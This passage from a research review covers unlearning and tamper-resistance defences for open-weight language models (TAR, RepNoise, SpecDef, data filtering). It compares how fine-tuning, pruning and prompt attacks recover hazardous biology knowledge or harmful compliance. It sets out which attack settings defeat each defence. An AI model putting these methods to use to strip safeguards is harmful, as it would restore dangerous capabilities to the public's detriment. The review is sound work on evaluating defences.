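In a separate experiment, Che and colleagues ran the attacks on nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other developers had released. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests. They included Meta's original and versions trained with representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and TAR. The ninth was an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, measured how far each model complied with harmful requests.

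The adversarial fine-tuning runs used 16 to 64 examples of an assistant complying and lasted two to 16 steps. Each of the eight refusal-trained models complied with more harmful requests after at least one form of fine-tuning. In the model with latent adversarial training, no prompt attack, pruning or disturbance of its activations raised the harmful response rate by more than nine points, but the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning raised it by 20 and 21 points.

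These models were never meant to lose the knowledge they refuse to share, so their failure is less surprising than that of the unlearned models. The result extends the earlier findings of Qi and colleagues to models specifically trained to resist jailbreaks. Che and colleagues note that nine models are too few to establish reliable correlations between attacks. The main text lists Wikipedia articles as the training data for the harmless fine-tuning run, but the appendix lists a collection of chat conversations.

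### Using tampering to anticipate prompt attacks

To see how the attacks on the unlearned models were related, Che and colleagues tabulated the gain in WMDP-Bio accuracy for each of the 65 models under each of the 11 attacks. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores and applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that reproduce most of the variation in a large table. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation, so a model's response to a few attacks gives a good idea of its response to the rest. The strongest pattern separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks.

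Fine-tuning was also usually the stronger attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning did at least as well as the private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The private attack was a fair test because only the team members affiliated with the institute knew its details, so the others could not have adjusted their methods to it. The counts are less decisive than they seem, because most of the models are successive snapshots from eight training runs rather than independent cases.

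Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, more likely to be too high than too low. The estimate can far exceed what any known prompt achieves. For representation rerouting, tampering reached 66 per cent and the best prompt 28 per cent. Milder tampering was a better guide to which models were more vulnerable to prompts. Gains from disturbing the activations, pruning, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia tended to rise and fall with gains from prompt attacks.

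Combining prompt and tampering attacks somewhat improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would work on each model. In Che and colleagues' linear regressions with four attacks as predictors, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be among them. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks. Tampering was also of little use for predicting a model's score on the institute's own test of dual-use biology. Only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia had more than a weak relation to the part of that score that WMDP-Bio did not already predict.

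Casper (2025) argued in an April talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, that tampering outperforms prompting across the literature, and that resistance to it should be a priority for both open and closed models. The refusal experiment is an exception. Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the testing company Haize Labs, generally outperformed the fine-tuning runs. On the model with latent adversarial training, it raised the harmful response rate by 43 points, about twice as much as either kind of fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning might have done better than Cascade, since Lermen and colleagues had removed nearly all of a larger model's refusals. How cautious a tampering test is therefore depends on how much tampering the testers do.

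## Defences built to survive fine-tuning, and what a developer can claim

TAR was the only method in Che and colleagues' comparison that kept most of the hazardous knowledge suppressed. It prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and claimed that its safeguards hold up under hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

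### TAR's training loop

For hazardous biology, training went as follows:

1. The researchers suppressed the knowledge with a method similar to RMU.
2. They attacked a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. They computed a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using hazardous text.
4. They updated the original weights to lower that loss, together with a retain loss.
5. They repeated the attack and the update 750 times.

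Written as one objective, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}} = 1$ for biology. An exact gradient would have to follow the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed displacement $\delta$, so that $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \delta$. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

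The obvious tamper-resistance loss rewards the model for raising the attacker's loss. When the researchers tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then came back down. Maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, worked better. This eventually held off the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

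Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attacks was 35.2 per cent for TAR and 64.9 per cent for RMU, against 70.5 per cent for the undefended model. But TAR also lowered accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that it was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training.

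An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker needs only one method that works. If 24 attacks left accuracy at 33 per cent and two raised it to 62, the average would still be 35.2. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made this objection to an earlier version of the TAR paper. That version listed 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but 20 of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, a method that largely broke the defence.

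### Retests of TAR and RepNoise

Qi, Wei and colleagues first posted their results in December 2024. They ran three of the TAR paper's own attacks five times each with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, among other things. The published accuracies all fell within the range of the new results. But for every attack, the highest accuracy in the five runs exceeded 60 per cent, including two attacks that the TAR paper had reported as complete failures.

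Qi, Wei and colleagues also found a likely reason for the failures. The attacker's loss spiked in the first few steps, much as it had with the loss function that Tamirisa and colleagues rejected. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates damaged the model before it could recover anything. When fine-tuning began with smaller updates, the loss fell smoothly and accuracy largely recovered every time. Accuracy also largely recovered when they trained only on the retain set.

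RepNoise had similar problems. Its developers had turned off shuffling of the training data. With shuffling on, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions.

### Models that never learned the material

The return of knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data suggests that it was still in the weights, but Che and colleagues had no model that had never learned it for comparison. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the unlearned data. In one experiment they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures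 of aeroplanes.

After unlearning, the network classified about half of these pictures correctly. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, without any of the 500, raised this to nearly 100 per cent for several unlearning methods. A network retrained from scratch without the pictures also started at about 50 per cent, because of what it had learned from other aeroplanes, but the same fine-tuning did not raise its accuracy. The retain set therefore could not explain the difference, so the unlearned networks must have kept traces of the deleted pictures. Applying TAR as a second stage added no resistance.

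The choice of unusual pictures matters. Unlearned and retrained networks behaved alike on typical aeroplanes, since a network can classify a typical aeroplane picture it has never seen. A classifier's memory of single images is also quite different from a language model's knowledge of virology. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the simpler problem because nobody can list every text that taught a language model about a hazardous subject.

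O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) came closer to a control for language models by filtering the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

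O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking, or representation rerouting, quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. That took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which the researchers acknowledge is not much in absolute terms. They expect good training data, rather than computation, to be the attacker's main obstacle, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand.

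Filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous information when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, and they might do the same with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer. Filtering also seems to work less well against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour does not depend on precise facts from a small share of the training documents.

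### Repair and recovery

Fine-tuning can raise an unlearned model's accuracy by repairing damage from the unlearning, without restoring the removed knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores changed the models in very different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, about 10,000-fold on the texts to be forgotten and about 100-fold on related texts the model should have kept, but did not change it on Wikipedia. A model that predicts ordinary biology texts this badly may score higher on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning simply because it can process the questions again.

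The filtered models provide some evidence that repair is not the main explanation. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to a filtered model, which disrupted its response to biology even though it had little hazardous knowledge to recover. The resulting model resisted fine-tuning at least as well as the model with filtering alone. If repairing this disruption accounted for most of the gains in other experiments, fine-tuning should have sharply raised this model's score too. But circuit breaking may do less damage than RMU, so the comparison doesn't show how much of RMU's recovery was repair.

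### Results from 2026

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested ten earlier defences on WMDP-Bio at a range of learning rates in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They stopped each run when accuracy passed 60 per cent or after about 510 steps. The table gives average accuracy at the start, the result at the lowest learning rate, and the number of steps needed at the highest learning rate.

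| Model | Start | Lowest rate | Steps to pass 60% at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 61% after 93 steps | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 61% after 120 steps | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 41% | Not tested | 126 |

Someone who tested TAR only at the lowest learning rate would have concluded that it worked. At the highest, it lasted about three times as many fine-tuning steps as RMU, which is an improvement but far short of what its developers had reported. None of the ten defences withstood every learning rate.

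The result for the filtered model conflicts with the resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues reported. Hidden knowledge is unlikely to fully explain the result, because even their unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. A filtered model that passes 60 per cent must have learned something new, either biology or better test-taking. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full benchmark, so they used versions of the test that reduce such shortcuts. Differences in the test and the higher learning rate may explain part of the conflict, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

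Rosati and colleagues also proposed a defence called SpecDef, which makes fine-tuning unstable without changing the model's answers. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef writes a matrix $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ as a product of two layers,

$$W = \big(U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top\big),$$

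where $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is $\Sigma$ with its largest singular values multiplied by a constant. The product is still $W$, but the loss now changes so steeply with the weights that ordinary updates overshoot.

The researchers applied SpecDef to a Llama model already unlearned with ELM, multiplying the top 25 singular values in five layers by 10,000. Fine-tuning then wrecked the model within about 13 steps on average at each of five learning rates, with three seeds each, and accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. Even much larger multipliers changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than about one point. The researchers also tried three optimisers better suited to steep losses. Muon, the most effective of these, sometimes recovered knowledge at a multiplier of 10,000, and every run failed only when the multiplier was raised to 100,000.

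This test is more demanding than those most earlier defences received, but Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands a defence like SpecDef can restore fast training by adding layers. The resources this takes grow in proportion to the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods mainly against accidental misuse and unskilled attackers. SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

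Refusal training also failed to withstand tampering in 2026. *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and searched over 40 settings for each combination. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most 10 per cent. All 21 models became harmful, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama, but it had also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

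### Four claims about a removed capability

A developer's claim that a model has "unlearned" a hazardous subject can mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not answer | Ordinary questions in several formats, including free-text replies | All models, as a minimum |
| Known prompts do not elicit the answer | Prompt attacks designed for this safeguard, with the effort stated | Mainly closed models |
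| The safeguard survives a stated amount of fine-tuning | Varied data, learning rates and seeds, with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the worst result reported | Open-weight models and closed models that customers can fine-tune |
| The knowledge is absent | Recovery no greater than in a model that never learned the material | All models, but most of all open-weight ones |

Even the claim that a model does not answer is easy to get wrong. An early release of TAR scored about 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio when testers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and read the full replies, it scored above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning. A later release fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

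When customers can only prompt a closed model, the claim that matters most in practice is that it resists prompt attacks. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for this setting, so one can fairly object that fine-tuning attacks test it against a threat it was not built for. In Che and colleagues' experiment, prompt attacks recovered little of the unlearned knowledge after RMU. Łucki and colleagues' prompts recovered more, but their search used the model's gradients, which outsiders cannot compute for a closed model. The objection about fine-tuning doesn't apply to companies that sell it, and Li and colleagues had also recommended unlearning for that setting.

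A developer who claims that a model resists fine-tuning should specify which attacks the claim covers. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to the rating of household safes, where a TL-15 label means that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A limited claim can still be useful. When the TamperBench team restricted the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, the Booster defence lowered Qwen3-8B's post-attack StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster was largely ineffective against a full-strength attack, so a developer could claim that it protects against a short run with a little harmful data, but not against someone determined to remove the safeguard.

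A defence that survives fine-tuning does not show that the knowledge is absent from the model. SpecDef leaves the knowledge in place and interferes with the training that would recover it, and TAR seems to have done the same unintentionally. To claim absence, a developer needs a comparison like the one Siddiqui and colleagues made with retrained networks. For a large language model, the nearest equivalent to a retrained network is a model trained on filtered data, and even then the developer has to show that the filter removed the relevant documents.

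As Deeb and Roger point out, a model that retains hazardous knowledge may still be safe if the knowledge is hard enough to reach. A safeguard is strong enough if defeating it takes more effort than learning the material elsewhere, but one that fails after 66 fine-tuning steps is not. Lacking the knowledge doesn't always make a model safe either, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a hazardous passage they had never seen before.

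In *Deep Ignorance*, Casper and his coauthors argue that tamper resistance matters for closed models too, because filters on a company's inputs and outputs will sometimes fail, and a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour. Che and colleagues' results support a cautious version of this argument, since fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. But the argument does not hold for a defence that works only by disrupting the attacker's training, as SpecDef does, because the model can resist fine-tuning and still produce the harmful behaviour when given the right prompt.

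A developer can test a model as though its safeguards had already failed, and so avoid relying on them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and in biology they also gave it a web browser. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than existing open-weight models.

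This supports a claim about the model's highest measured capability without assuming that its refusals would last. The estimate depends on how well OpenAI fine-tuned the model, and better methods could later draw more capability from the same weights, which the company cannot recall. The approach also works only for models that stay below the danger threshold after such training. For a model that exceeds it, the developer would need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning or would have to keep the weights private.
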